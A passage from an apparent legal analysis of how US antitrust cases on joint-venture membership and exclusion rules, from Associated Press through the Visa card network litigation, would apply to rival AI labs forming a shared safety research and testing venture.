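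Justice Owen Roberts, joined by Chief Justice Harlan Stone, thought AP's members were simply keeping what they had paid to produce. Anyone could send a reporter to cover the same events, and AP did not stop them. Its two main competitors, United Press and the International News Service, together spent about $18 million in 1942, compared with AP's $13 million. More than 600 American newspapers took United Press without belonging to AP. Both competitors also had contracts requiring a rival newspaper to pay the existing customer before it could get the service, and Roberts could not see why AP's rules were worse.

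Roberts complained that Black never said which violation he had found. Roberts saw no proof that AP's members meant to destroy competition or had unreasonably restrained it, and he saw no monopoly. Black seemed to him to be combining the three charges, but "nothing added to nothing will not add up to something." Roberts predicted that AP would have to answer to a court whenever it turned a newspaper away. He also worried that an AP open to everyone might drive out the other agencies and become a monopoly. Hand had already considered this danger and thought it remote. He also saw no harm in such a monopoly, since everyone could join it.

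Justice Frank Murphy's dissent rested on the evidence and is the one that fits best with how courts now apply the rule of reason. He was willing to believe that the by-laws might restrain trade unreasonably, but he thought the government had not proved it and would have sent the case back for a fuller examination of the facts. The undisputed facts mostly favored AP, since many papers had flourished without it and some had left it for a competitor. He also distinguished the earlier boycott cases that Black had cited, saying the groups in those cases had used coercion or other unfair means, such as refusing to buy from wholesalers who sold directly to consumers. AP had only declined to share its own product. Murphy accepted that an order like this one could be reasonable if the facts supported it.

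Murphy seems to have been right that the proof of actual harm was thin. Black answered that he didn't need it, because the by-laws treated applicants who competed with existing members worse than other applicants, and gave those members a say in whether to apply the worse treatment. A venture whose membership rule does not mention competition would therefore give a court much less to condemn on its face.

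### What the decree required

The Supreme Court upheld the decree in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *U.S. vs. The Associated Press, et al* (1944). The decree canceled AP's admission rules and barred it from adopting new ones with a similar purpose or effect. But it expressly allowed by-laws "which will restrict admission" if they met two requirements. Members could not have the power to impose or waive conditions for an applicant in their own city and field. The by-laws also had to state that AP would not consider how admission would affect the applicant's ability to compete with those members.

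The decree set no price and no admission standards. AP apparently could still have rejected a newspaper for a reason unrelated to competition, such as inability to pay. Hand admitted that members might still consider competition when they voted, whatever the by-laws said, but he would not assume that they would, and he thought the court could go no further.

The government thought this left a gap, because AP could write stricter conditions for competitors into the by-laws without giving any member power over an individual applicant. It therefore asked for a ban on payments to members and for the same procedure and conditions for every applicant, whether or not the applicant would compete with a member. The Supreme Court did not change the decree's wording, partly because the government had chosen to argue the case on a narrow set of undisputed facts. But the Court interpreted the decree to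 mean that AP had to furnish its news to members' competitors "without discrimination," whether through its membership rules or otherwise. By-laws that set stricter conditions for competitors would very likely have violated that requirement.

The decree protected only applicants that published newspapers in the United States or its territories. This territorial limit was workable because newspapers mostly competed within one city. It would be odd for AI, since a lab based in Paris can sell its models in New York. The decree therefore gives little guidance on whether American labs could exclude a foreign one.

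### AP could still keep its news from outsiders

The decree was more lenient toward AP's exclusivity rules than toward its admission rules. It held that the ban on serving non-members and the rule that members could give their spontaneous news only to AP were unlawful only when "taken in connection with" the restrictions on joining.

Hand thought both rules would be valid by themselves. News loses its value quickly, and members would get little for their money if others could have the reports at the same time. The government accepted that the ban on serving non-members prevented free riding by papers that had not shared the cost or taken on the other obligations of membership, and it did not attack the ban in itself. AP's fault was refusing membership to papers that were willing to pay.

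The government objected to the rule against members giving their own news to outsiders, even if AP opened its membership. It argued that AP could get the news without the rule, and that the rule would cut competing agencies off from even more newspapers as AP grew. The Supreme Court declined to ban the rule permanently. Labs might want a similar rule under which members reported dangerous failures only to the venture. Hand's reason for allowing AP's rule would be weaker there, because a warning about a dangerous model keeps its value to members even if outsiders hear it.

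AP also had an exclusive contract with the Canadian Press, a similar cooperative whose members had about 95% of Canadian newspaper circulation. Since 1935 the two had agreed to supply their news only to each other, each in its own territory. The government argued that competing American agencies could not build a comparable Canadian service. Even Murphy, who voted for AP, found this contract hard to justify. Yet the courts treated it like the other exclusivity rules and suspended it only until AP changed its admission rules.

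AP adopted new by-laws on November 28, 1945. *Modification of Judgment* (Hand, Swan and Hand, 1946) then lifted the bans on the exclusivity rules and the Canadian contract, and suspended the decree's admission provisions for as long as the new by-laws stayed in force. AP was again free to withhold its news from non-members.

### The narrow and broad readings

Lawyers can read the "Associated Press doctrine" narrowly or broadly. On the narrow reading, competitors who run a joint venture may not block or burden an applicant because it competes with them, but they may restrict membership for other reasons. The broad reading would require competitors who jointly control something valuable to share it with their rivals on non-discriminatory terms, even if the rivals could manage without it.

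Some of Black's language supports the broad reading. He rejected the indispensability test, gave little weight to the members' property rights, and described the decree as requiring AP to supply news to competitors without discrimination. A lab seeking to join a safety research venture would quote all three passages.

The narrow reading fits the case as a whole better. Black described his holding as modest. He held that a group can't protect a plan to stifle competition by calling it a membership rule. The decree let AP restrict admission and, once it had changed its by-laws, refuse to serve nonmembers. Douglas, whose vote Black needed, said explicitly that AP did not have to serve all applicants. The Supreme Court's 2004 opinion in *Trinko* described the remedy as non-discriminatory admission to a club.

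Even the narrow reading is demanding, because the government won without proving that AP had a monopoly, that newspapers needed it, or that it had driven anyone out of business. AP's size clearly mattered, since both Hand and Black would have allowed small exclusive arrangements. But neither said how large a group had to be before it lost the right to keep competitors out.

The decree would also be harder to apply to AI labs than it was to newspapers. Most AP members were in different cities and did not compete with one another. If the *Tribune* had no say over the *Sun*'s application, hundreds of other newspapers could still decide it, though Hand doubted they would be impartial. The leading AI labs all compete with one another, and most would compete with any lab that applied. If no member could set conditions for its own competitor, there might be no members left to decide. The labs would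 probably have to adopt fixed admission standards and let someone independent apply them.

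## Expulsion, certification and listing services: the tests for membership rules

Black condemned AP's by-laws without requiring proof that they had harmed anyone. If that were the general rule, almost any venture that turned away a competitor would risk antitrust liability. The U.S. Supreme Court came close to adopting it in two cases from the early 1960s but retreated in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers, Inc. v. Pacific Stationery & Printing Co.* (1985). An excluded firm that wants the exclusion condemned per se must now first show that the group has market power or controls something that rivals need.

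### A safety seal and a telephone line

The facts alleged in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Radiant Burners, Inc. v. Peoples Gas Light and Coke Company* (1961) resemble what an outside lab might fear from a safety research venture. Radiant Burners made a ceramic gas burner for heating houses. The American Gas Association, a trade group, tested burners in its laboratories for safety, usefulness and durability and gave a seal of approval to those that passed. Radiant submitted its burner twice and did not get the seal. It sued the association and ten of its members, some of which made competing burners. It claimed that the tests were not objective, that its competitors influenced them, and that its burner was safer and more efficient than ones the association had approved. It also claimed that gas utilities in the association refused to supply gas for unapproved burners.

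The lower courts dismissed the case before trial. The appeals court thought the public had suffered no harm, since Radiant had not shown that sales of gas burners had fallen appreciably or that buyers were missing a product that was better overall. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed. It focused on the utilities' refusal to supply gas, because people won't buy a burner they can't get gas for, however good it is. The Court allowed Radiant to pursue its claims without deciding whether they were true.

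The refusal to supply gas mattered more than the missing seal. In a later case, *Allied Tube*, the U.S. Supreme Court noted that firms face closer scrutiny when they act together to enforce a standard than when they merely agree on one. A venture that published its test results and let customers decide for themselves would therefore face less legal risk than one whose members agreed not to do business with a developer that failed. Some labs belong to companies that also sell cloud computing, as Google does. If such companies agreed to host only models that the venture had approved, their agreement would look much like the gas utilities' refusal.

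The other case began with two securities firms that Harold Silver ran in Dallas. They did not belong to the New York Stock Exchange but traded over the counter, where dealers buy and sell directly with one another, and they needed current prices from larger firms. Ten Exchange members gave one of the firms direct telephone lines to their trading desks. The Exchange temporarily approved most of the lines in the summer of 1958, but in February 1959 it told its members to disconnect them. Silver telephoned, wrote and traveled to New York to ask why, and the Exchange repeatedly answered that its policy was not to say. According to Silver, one firm soon stopped operating and the other shrank.

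In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the U.S. Supreme Court said that disconnecting the lines would ordinarily have been a group boycott and illegal per se. The Court held that the restraint was collective because the members had promised on joining to obey the Exchange's directives, even though they had never met to discuss Silver.

The Exchange had a possible excuse, however, because the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 required it to police its members, which could include keeping them away from unreliable outsiders. The Securities and Exchange Commission could order changes to the Exchange's rules but had no power to review how the Exchange applied them to a particular firm. The Court therefore left that review to judges in antitrust cases, who were to excuse the Exchange only as far as the aims of the Act required. Harming a firm without telling it why or letting it reply served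 none of those aims, so the Exchange lost. It had disclosed most of its reasons during the lawsuit, but the Court did not consider whether they were good.

### A cooperative expels one of its members

Northwest Wholesale Stationers was a cooperative that bought and warehoused office supplies for about 100 retailers in the Pacific Northwest. Outsiders could buy from it at the same price as members, but at the end of each year it returned its profits to the members as a rebate on their purchases. Pacific Stationery joined in 1958 and sold supplies both wholesale and retail. In 1974 the cooperative barred members from doing both but let Pacific stay. A controlling stake in Pacific changed hands in 1977, and the new owners apparently broke another by-law by not formally telling the cooperative. In 1978 the members voted to expel Pacific without warning, explanation or a hearing. Pacific said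 it was expelled because of its wholesale business, while the cooperative said the reason was the failure to report the change of ownership.

The loss seems to have been small. In its last year as a member, Pacific received about $10,000 in rebates, roughly 0.13% of its sales of about $7.6 million. It offered no other evidence of how the expulsion had hurt its ability to compete.

The federal district court in Oregon applied the rule of reason and ruled for the cooperative without a trial, because it saw possible damage to Pacific but no restraint of competition. The Ninth Circuit reversed in *Pacific Stationery & Printing Co. v. Northwest Wholesale Stationers, Inc.* (1983). It considered a joint refusal to deal with a rival on equal terms illegal per se, unless Congress had authorized the industry to regulate itself. It thought a statute that lets cooperatives pay rebates gave that authorization,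 but it read *Silver* to mean that only groups with fair procedures could benefit from such a statute, and this cooperative had none.

All seven justices who took part in the case voted to reverse the appeals court. Justice William Brennan, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court, said that the statute protected rebates from the law on price discrimination and had no effect on the Sherman Act. He also thought the lack of a hearing could not decide the case, because holding a hearing does not affect whether an expulsion is illegal per se.

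Brennan found that the groups behind earlier per se boycotts had often cut a competitor off from a supply, facility or market it needed, and had frequently dominated the market. They usually had no plausible argument that the boycott made the market more efficient. A boycott did not need all of these features to be illegal per se, but the stationers' case looked quite different. Buying cooperatives help small shops cut their prices and keep goods in stock, and they need rules to function. The rule on reporting a change of owner, for instance, could help the cooperative judge whether a member would pay its bills. Brennan concluded that courts could not presume an expulsion harmful unless the cooperative had "market power or exclusive access to an element essential to effective competition."

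He kept *Associated Press* on the list of per se boycotts, but described it as a case in which a dominant group denied its competitors important sources of news. Black had put much less weight on dominance. A plaintiff today could not count on winning as the government did in 1945 without also showing that the group was powerful.

### What a plaintiff has to prove

Pacific did not meet the threshold because it relied on the lack of a hearing and offered no evidence of the cooperative's power. A plaintiff that wants per se treatment must show either that the group has power in a defined market or that only the group has access to something the plaintiff needs. If the court then applies the per se rule, the defendants cannot justify the exclusion by its benefits. The plaintiff must still prove an agreement and, to win damages, an injury to its own business.

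Reaching the threshold may not be enough, because the U.S. Supreme Court set it as a minimum and did not hold that every expulsion by a powerful group was illegal per se. Brennan's list of features included the lack of a plausible justification, so a court might still apply the rule of reason to a powerful venture with a good reason for its rule.

A plaintiff below the threshold can still sue under the rule of reason. But because it failed to show market power, it would probably need direct evidence of harm to competition, such as higher prices after the expulsion.

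The threshold also defeats much of the purpose of a per se rule, which is to spare courts a long inquiry into the market. Brennan acknowledged that a judge might need a more detailed picture of the market than this case provided just to decide which rule to apply.

Two of the opinion's footnotes would help an excluded firm. In one, Brennan noted that Pacific could still buy supplies from the cooperative, which had refused only to deal with it on equal terms. He said that even this might be illegal per se if it put a competitor at a "severe competitive disadvantage." So a venture that sold test reports to outsiders, but charged them far more than members or delivered the reports months late, would not necessarily be safe. The other footnote addressed Pacific's claim that the members had known about the change of ownership all along and used the reporting rule as a pretext. Brennan wrote that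 if an expulsion had little to do with the cooperative's legitimate purposes, a court might infer that the members meant to harm competition, but it should consider this under the rule of reason.

An excluded AI lab would probably find market power easier to prove than exclusive access to something essential. It could add up the members' sales of advanced models, but it would struggle to call the venture's tests essential if it could write its own. However, the Court did not say in which market to measure power. The cooperative was a wholesaler and its members were retailers, and a group can be strong at one level and weak at the other. Labs would argue over whether to measure power in the sale of models or in safety testing.

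### Notice and a hearing

*Northwest* did not overrule *Silver*. In *Silver*, the Exchange relied on its statutory duty to police its members to excuse a boycott that was otherwise illegal, and the Court rejected that excuse because the Exchange had denied Silver a fair hearing. Unless Congress gave AI labs a similar duty to police one another, a rejected applicant could not win an antitrust case simply because the venture had refused it a hearing.

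A venture would still have good reasons to explain its decisions and hear the applicant. In *Silver*, the U.S. Supreme Court thought that people make fewer unfounded accusations when they must state them openly, and that the accused firm can often clear up one-sided information. A record of the reasons also helps a court review the decision. A venture that first gives its reason in court invites the suspicion of pretext that Brennan described. A venture that skips these steps might also face claims under other laws. The *Silver* opinion cited state court decisions that held unions, clubs and other associations liable for taking away a valuable right without fair procedures.

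The Exchange objected that disclosing its reasons and sources would expose it to defamation suits. The Court answered that defamation law already protects many such communications, and that the Exchange could limit a hearing to the parties and the necessary witnesses. In a dissent that Justice John Harlan joined, Justice Potter Stewart worried more about delay. He thought the public interest might sometimes require the Exchange to take at least preliminary action very quickly. A safety research venture could have the same need if it suspected a member of leaking instructions for getting around models' safeguards. The venture could suspend the member's access at once and hold the hearing soon afterward.

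### Packing the vote on a safety standard

Fair procedure matters more when competitors write a standard that other people rely on. The National Fire Protection Association had more than 31,500 members, including manufacturers, insurers, firefighters and government representatives. It published the National Electrical Code, which many state and local governments adopted as law with little or no change. Private laboratories normally would not certify products that fell short of the code, and many insurers would not cover buildings that violated it.

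In 1980 almost all electrical conduit, the tubing that carries wires through walls and floors, was steel. A manufacturer of plastic conduit asked the association to approve its product, and one of the association's professional panels agreed. The members then had to vote at their annual meeting. Caution had some scientific basis, because plastic conduit might give off toxic fumes in a high-rise fire.

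The steel companies brought their own voters to the meeting. According to the appeals court's opinion in *Indian Head Inc v. Allied Tube & Conduit Corporation* (1987), Allied Tube, the country's largest maker of steel conduit, pledged to bring at least 100 people and eventually recruited 155, including the wife of a sales director. The steel companies together recruited 230 people and spent more than $100,000 on their membership and attendance. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell them how and when to vote. Plastic conduit lost by 394 votes to 390. The association's board rejected an appeal because the steel companies had got around its rules without breaking them.

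The plastic manufacturer sued, and a jury found Allied liable under the rule of reason, awarding $3.8 million before trebling. The jury reached this verdict even though it accepted that Allied had acted partly out of a genuine belief that plastic conduit was unsafe.

Allied claimed immunity under the *Noerr* doctrine, which lets competitors work together to persuade the government to restrict their rivals. It argued that influencing the code was the most effective way to influence the governments that copied it. In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument by seven votes to two. No government had given the association official authority, and many of its decision-makers had a financial interest in the outcome. The damages also covered only sales lost through the code's own influence on the market, not sales lost because governments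 had made it law.

The Court explained that antitrust law allows competitors to set standards together on the understanding that they will act impartially and that buyers will benefit. Safety standards can do a lot of good when they rest on objective expert judgment and the process prevents interested members from biasing the result. Allied had followed the association's rules, but that was no defense because the rules lacked adequate safeguards. The Court did not specify what safeguards would be adequate. It also declined to review whether Allied had violated the Sherman Act, so it ruled only on immunity. By then the association had approved plastic conduit, first for buildings of fewer than three stories in the 1984 code and then for all buildings in 1987.

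Justice Byron White, joined by Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, thought the decision would expose people who help write safety codes to antitrust suits without making the limits clear. The criticism is fair, since the majority said everything depended on the context and nature of the conduct, and called the case "close to the line."

In a safety research venture run by rival labs, a vote could be biased even if no one packed the meeting. If independent experts set the standard for passing, the labs could still submit evidence and argue for their views, as the Court said Allied was free to do.

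### The listing service in Columbus, Georgia

*Northwest* is mainly about how powerful a group must be. The Fifth Circuit's *United States v. Realty Multi-List Inc* (1980) is more useful for judging the membership rule itself. In 1967, eight real estate brokers in Columbus, Georgia, set up Realty Multi-List, a multiple listing service through which brokers pooled information about the properties they had for sale. Any member could find a buyer for another member's listing and split the commission with that member. Members could cooperate with an outsider on a particular sale but could not show the outsider the listing book.

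By 1976 the service had more than 45 member firms, over 4,300 listings and more than $50 million in sales. It had once had competitors in the county, but none were left. One broker testified that his firm's sales had doubled in the year after he joined, and that other members sold about half of his listings.

An applicant originally needed a state license, a favorable recommendation from the membership committee and the votes of 85% of active members. It also had to buy a share in the service. The founders had paid $200 for a share, but by 1973 the price was $3,000. During negotiations with the government, the service replaced the 85% vote with a simple majority, then abolished the vote and reduced the price to $1,000. An applicant still had to keep an office in the county open during customary business hours, have a favorable credit report and business reputation, and buy a share at whatever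 price the directors set. If the credit report raised any question, the directors voted on the applicant.

The trial judge approved all of these criteria. The government argued that a service this important could require members only to hold a state license and pay a proportionate share of the costs of developing, maintaining and improving it, including reasonable reserves. It asked the appeals court to hold the criteria illegal per se or, failing that, unreasonable.

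The Fifth Circuit declined to apply the per se rule after looking at how listing services work. Under the test it adopted, a service with enough market power must have a legitimate need for each of its membership criteria, and each criterion must be no broader than that need requires. The government had to show only that the criteria could harm competition, not that they already had. The court found the criteria unreasonable on their face. It reversed the judgment for the service but declined to enter judgment for the government, and sent the case back to the trial judge.

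The trial judge's reasons look weak under this test. He had accepted the credit and reputation requirement because the service could assess it objectively and because a license did not prove that a broker was still fit for membership. But the report covered personal as well as business matters, and in doubtful cases the directors, who competed with the applicant, decided what it meant. If the service was worried about unpaid bills, it could have asked for a deposit.

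The office-hours requirement kept out part-time brokers. The judge thought members should be easy to reach and feared that part-timers would sell or give away the listings. A full-time broker could do that too, so a rule that banned and penalized leaks would have addressed the danger more directly.

The judge defended the share price as fair to members who had already bought shares. He also found that a share was worth more than $1,000 and that members could recover their investment if the service dissolved. The price was more defensible than AP's entry fee, which went to the newcomer's competitors. But the by-law let the directors set the price, and they had already raised it to 15 times what the founders paid. Under the government's approach, the service would have had to base the price on its costs.

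If a safety research venture admitted only labs with "a good reputation for safety," its rule would have the same problem as the listing service's reputation requirement. A requirement to keep the venture's test questions on secure computers would be much easier to defend, especially if it applied equally to every member and an independent auditor checked compliance.

Unlike the Columbus service, the listing service that the government challenged in Atlanta had a competitor. The U.S. Department of Justice argued that brokers still needed access to First Multiple Listing Service to compete in the area north of the city, because the other service worked mainly to the east and many of them found it of limited use. Both sides consented to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia's *Final Judgment* (1984), which ended the case without a trial or any admission, so the court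 never ruled on this argument. An excluded lab might make a similar argument if the only other venture open to it tested for different dangers.

### Listing services since 2022

Recent lawsuits have been more about online access to listings than about who may join. PLS.com ran a private network on which brokers shared homes that they were not advertising through the main listing services. The National Association of Realtors, the largest trade group for American real estate agents, then adopted a rule for its affiliated services that required brokers to submit any home they marketed publicly to the local listing service within one business day. PLS.com sued, alleging that the rule destroyed its business because brokers had little reason to use a private network for homes they also had to list elsewhere. A trial judge dismissed the lawsuit, but in 2022 the federal appeals court for the western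 states revived it, holding that PLS.com had adequately alleged a group boycott that was illegal per se. As in *Radiant Burners*, the court did not decide whether the allegations were true, but the ruling shows that per se claims against powerful groups can still survive dismissal after *Northwest*.

REX, a discount brokerage, was less successful. The property website Zillow had moved homes that were not on a listing service, including REX's, to a separate tab to comply with listing services' rules, which followed a model rule from the same trade group. REX sued Zillow and the trade group and lost in the same appeals court in 2025, partly because the model rule was optional. The rule therefore did not by itself prove that the trade group and the listing services had agreed to impose it. Labs would similarly run less risk if their venture published recommendations that each lab was really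 free to ignore, though a court could still find an agreement if the labs had privately promised one another to follow them.

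## The credit-card networks and the case for closed ventures

By the late 1980s almost any American bank could join Visa, but the owner of the Discover card could not. In 1994 a federal appeals court allowed Visa to keep Discover's owner out. In 2003 another appeals court struck down Visa and MasterCard rules that barred their member banks from issuing rival cards. The Discover case started an argument among lawyers and economists, some with ties to one side, about when a successful venture should have to admit a rival.

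### Discover's owner tries to join

These facts come from the Tenth Circuit's decision in *SCFC ILC, Inc. v. Visa USA, Inc.* (1994). Visa was a joint venture of about 6,000 financial institutions. It ran the system that processed payments, while each member issued its own cards and set its own interest rates and fees. Any institution eligible for federal deposit insurance could join. In 1985 the retailer Sears, which then owned the financial firm Dean Witter, launched Discover, a competing card with its own network. By 1991 Sears had issued about 24 million Discover cards.

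A Sears bank applied to join Visa in 1988. Visa's board responded with Bylaw 2.06, which barred any applicant that issued Discover or American Express cards, directly or through an affiliate, or any other card the board considered competitive. The board then turned the bank down. Two years later Sears bought the assets of a failed Utah savings and loan, including a Visa membership. Sears planned to use the membership to launch a national Visa card called Prime Option, charging 9.9% interest for two months and 15.9% after that. Sears had ordered 1.5 million cards when Visa found out by accident, stopped the printing and invoked the bylaw. Sears sued under section 1 of the Sherman Act.

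A Utah jury found for Sears in 1992, according to American Banker's *Excerpts from Appeals Court Decision*. Balto's *Access Demands to Payment Systems Joint Ventures* reports an estimate that the treble damages would have come to roughly $1 billion. The trial judge let the verdict stand but disagreed with it, saying that letting Sears in would probably harm competition more than keeping it out. The Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Utah, reversed.

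### Why Sears lost

Sears had to show that Visa had market power. Both sides agreed that the market was general-purpose charge cards in the United States, where Visa cards had 45.6%, MasterCard 26.4%, American Express 20.5% and Discover 5.5%. Most banks issued both Visa and MasterCard, so Sears's expert added their shares and got 72%. The Tenth Circuit thought this was the wrong comparison, because cardholders get their cards from issuers, and thousands of banks competed to issue them. The court put the largest issuer, Citicorp, at 21.9% of the market, but it seems to have divided Citicorp's 15.8% share of Visa and MasterCard volume by 72% when it should have multiplied. Multiplying gives 11.4%, the trial judge's figure, which strengthens the court's conclusion in Visa's favor.

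The expert also argued that a group able to pass a rule like Bylaw 2.06 must have market power. The court answered that every joint venture makes rules, and that a rule matters only if it raises prices, reduces output or takes advantage of barriers that rivals can't overcome. It found no evidence that this rule had done so.

The court was also not persuaded that consumers had lost anything. Sears said they had lost a cheap card, but it could have issued Prime Option through Discover, and it objected mainly that this didn't suit its branding strategy. The court thought judges should be especially careful to look for harm to consumers when the plaintiff is a successful competitor. There was evidence that a Visa director had voted for the bylaw to avoid price competition, but the court considered motive irrelevant if the rule did no harm.

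Sears's more interesting argument was that the bylaw discouraged companies from starting new networks. A Dean Witter executive testified that the company would never have launched Discover had it known that doing so would disqualify it from Visa. No new network card had appeared since the bylaw was adopted. If other companies reasoned the same way, the bylaw was protecting Visa from future competitors. The court dismissed this as speculation.

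The court accepted Visa's explanation that Sears would be free riding on a brand and payment system it had chosen to compete against. It relied on the case of Atlas, the moving-company venture that *Alston* later used as an example of a group too small to do harm. Atlas had stopped its local agents from using its name and equipment for interstate moves they sold on their own account. Sears replied that Visa was a network that admitted everybody else and worked better as it grew, so it could hardly compare itself to a small research laboratory protecting its discoveries. Balto notes that the court never directly answered this argument, and that Robert Bork, who had written the Atlas decision as a judge, filed a brief supporting Discover.

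Later events in the card market gave some support to Visa's position. Dean Witter had also applied to MasterCard, and the two settled in 1993 by having a member bank, NationsBank, issue a Prime Option MasterCard that also carried Dean Witter's brand. NationsBank had to cut the interest rate before the card launched because so many other low-rate cards had appeared in the meantime.

### What the court did with Associated Press

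The trial judge had relied on *Associated Press* to hold that Sears did not need to prove that Visa membership was essential. The Tenth Circuit distinguished the case on the grounds that a single AP member could veto a local rival and that nobody could duplicate AP's news service. Neither point fits the 1945 record well, since a majority vote could override an objection and AP had two large competitors.

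A better distinction, though the court did not draw it, is between excluding rivals of a venture's members and excluding owners of a rival venture. AP kept out newspapers that competed with its members. Visa admitted thousands of banks that competed with its members and kept out the owners of competing networks. A safety research venture that rejected a lab for selling rival models would be in AP's position. If it admitted such labs freely and rejected only a company that ran a rival testing venture, its position would be closer to Visa's.

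### The rules that tied the banks' hands

In 1991, Visa adopted another bylaw, under which any member that issued American Express or Discover cards would automatically lose its membership. MasterCard followed with a similar policy in 1996, and each network exempted the other's cards. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States* (2002) describes the rules as an effort to thwart competition from American Express and Discover.

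American Express issued its own cards, but since at least 1995 it had also been looking for banks to issue them. It found some abroad and one in Puerto Rico, where the rules did not apply. In the continental United States it found none, because a bank that accepted would have had to give up both Visa and MasterCard. The government sued, and after a 34-day trial without a jury, a judge ordered the networks to drop the rules. The Second Circuit upheld the order in *United States of America v. Visa U.S.A., Inc* (2003).

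This time the court looked at a market in which the networks are the sellers and the banks and merchants are their customers. There were four networks, and Visa and MasterCard together handled about 73% of the dollar volume. Merchants testified that they could not stop taking the two cards even if fees rose sharply. The evidence of harm was also much better than Sears's. Three named banks would have issued American Express cards if the rules had not stopped them. Visa and MasterCard were already giving banks millions of dollars in discounts to win their business, and witnesses expected more discounting if four networks were bidding instead of two. Abroad, where banks could issue American Express cards, Visa had improved its offers to them.

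The networks compared their rules to an exclusive contract between Coca-Cola and its truckers, which is usually lawful. The Second Circuit replied that Coca-Cola is one company, while Visa and MasterCard were "consortiums of competitors" whose members had agreed on how they would compete. The networks also argued that the rules kept their members loyal and cohesive. But banks had long issued both Visa and MasterCard cards without damaging either network, and banks abroad that also issued American Express cards had caused no trouble.

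### Why the two cases came out differently

The Second Circuit did not discuss the 1994 decision, so any explanation of how the two rulings fit together is an inference. The simplest explanation is that Visa's refusal left Sears as free as before to compete with its own network and cards, but the later rules took away customers that American Express wanted to sell to. Those rules amounted to an agreement among some 20,000 banks not to buy from two of the four sellers.

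Hovenkamp, in *Exclusivity Rules in Network Joint Ventures*, had made much the same distinction before the second case. He thinks rules that limit what members do outside a venture threaten competition more than rules against new members. In one of his examples, 100 firms make widgets at $5.00 each, or about $4.00 if they all market them jointly. One member invents a better product, the gidget, and the others forbid members to sell it. The other members gain whether the inventor gives in or leaves. If it gives in, consumers never see the gidget. If it leaves, its costs rise by a dollar while everyone else's rise by a cent, so consumers pay more for the gidget.

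The distinction between refusing applicants and restricting members is not perfectly clear. One court refused to add up the members' market shares, while the other relied on almost the same total. The Utah trial judge read Bylaw 2.06 to mean that Visa would expel a bank that developed a successful card of its own, so the bylaw also put pressure on existing members. The European Commission later condemned Visa's refusal to admit Discover's owner in Britain. But the distinction is still useful to labs, because a safety research venture takes much less legal risk by declining an application than by forbidding its members to test an outsider's model or to join a second venture.

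### The case for staying closed

Hovenkamp accepts that most ventures should be free to refuse latecomers. Suppose Kodak, Polaroid and General Electric invite Berkey Photo to help them develop a flash cube, and Berkey declines. Three years later the flash cube works and Berkey asks to join. If the law required the venture to admit Berkey, every firm would prefer to wait, and nobody would start the venture.

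Chang, Evans and Schmalensee (1997), in *Some Economic Principles for Guiding Antitrust Policy Towards Joint Ventures*, a paper Visa helped fund, extend this argument to ventures that come to control something vital. They imagine that all the major airlines had built the country's airports together in 1935. If the states had agreed to bar others from building nearby, a court might reasonably make the airlines share their landing slots. But if no one else had been willing to take the risk, and the airlines had invested only because they expected to keep the slots, Chang and colleagues would be very reluctant to make them share. The two cases could look alike by the time anyone sued.

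They also emphasize that joint ventures are fragile. Members have different interests and need some trust to reach decisions. A rival with its own competing business could join to slow the venture down or learn its plans. Witnesses for Visa had raised a version of this worry about Sears, which was large enough that it might have won a seat on the board.

Exclusion can also push an outsider to build a competitor, and Balto, then a lawyer at the Federal Trade Commission, gives examples of how competition can weaken when a venture admits its rivals instead. In New England in the 1980s, the bank BayBanks ran its own network of cash machines in competition with Yankee 24, a joint venture of smaller banks. BayBanks sued to join Yankee 24 and got in through a settlement. Yankee 24 promptly stopped offering the low prices it had used to attract banks, and consumers' fees soon rose. Much the same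 happened in Texas after the PULSE network admitted a member of its main competitor. Within six months, almost all of the competitor's other members had joined too. These accounts are short and lack controls, and customers also gained access to more machines, but the examples fit the theory well.

His evidence from credit cards is harder to interpret. Visa's predecessor once barred its banks from issuing the card that became MasterCard. It dropped the rule in the 1970s under threat of litigation, nearly every bank joined both networks, and the two largely stopped competing. In Canada, where banks still had to choose, merchants paid fees more than 40% lower and people used their cards about 60% more. Yet the Canadian rules also restricted which cards members could issue, which is what the Second Circuit condemned. The effects probably differed because in Canada each network used exclusivity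 against the other and had to compete for banks, while in the United States the two biggest networks had the same members and together used exclusivity against other networks.

In 1980, an American court upheld MasterCard's exclusivity rule in Canada, where MasterCard was the newcomer. The rule was to last only eight years, the time MasterCard expected its members to need to recover their start-up costs. A safety research venture could put a similar time limit on exclusivity.

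### How exclusion raises rivals' costs

The opposing argument starts from *Anticompetitive Exclusion* (Krattenmaker and Salop, 1986). A firm can profit from making its rivals less efficient even if it doesn't drive them out. Krattenmaker and Salop ask whether an exclusion significantly raises competitors' costs, and whether those higher costs let the excluding firms raise their prices. Suppose a venture won't sell safety tests to a lab, so the lab has to spend heavily on its own. If that makes the lab's models more expensive, and customers have few other places to go, the venture's members can charge more too. If plenty of other developers are selling similar models, the exclusion neither benefits the members nor harms consumers, however badly the excluded lab does.

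*You Keep On Knocking But You Can't Come In* (Carlton and Salop 1995) examines restrictions on access to joint ventures that supply their members with an input, as a safety research venture would. *Evaluating Joint Ventures* (Salop 2016) cites that article's warning that exclusion may harm consumers by keeping prices from falling. A court that only checks whether prices have risen can miss this harm. The warning bears directly on Sears's case, because the Tenth Circuit had stressed that prices had not risen, while Sears claimed that Prime Option would have lowered them.

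A venture's defenders often reply that a single company could refuse to share the same property. Visa complained to the Federal Trade Commission that nobody sues American Express or Discover for keeping their property to themselves. Balto agrees that ventures should face roughly the same test for access as single firms, as do Chang and colleagues. Hovenkamp, whom Dean Witter had consulted in the Visa case, explains why a venture's incentives differ from a single firm's. Suppose three divisions of General Motors each sell 100 cars at a profit of $1 per car. Buick then develops an improvement that raises its sales to 130 and cuts the others to 90 each. General Motors would gain $10 because it would sell 310 cars instead of 300. If the three were separate companies in a joint venture, the two that lost sales could outvote Buick and ban the improvement.

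This reply is strong when the dispute is about a rule that restrains members, but weaker when the venture simply refuses to admit a rival, because a single company would usually turn away a rival too. Hovenkamp also wants ventures to prove that free riding is real. He defines it narrowly, as taking the benefit of someone else's investment in a way that discourages such investment. He criticizes the Tenth Circuit for accepting Visa's claim without testing it. Even Atlas let its agents handle moves on their own account, as long as they used separate companies without its name or trucks.

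### Four rules and one example

Suppose three labs are each deciding whether to put $40 million into joint safety tests that have an even chance of working. If the tests work, customers will pay more for models that pass. A fourth lab that contributed nothing will then ask to join, and its entry would increase competition and lower prices.

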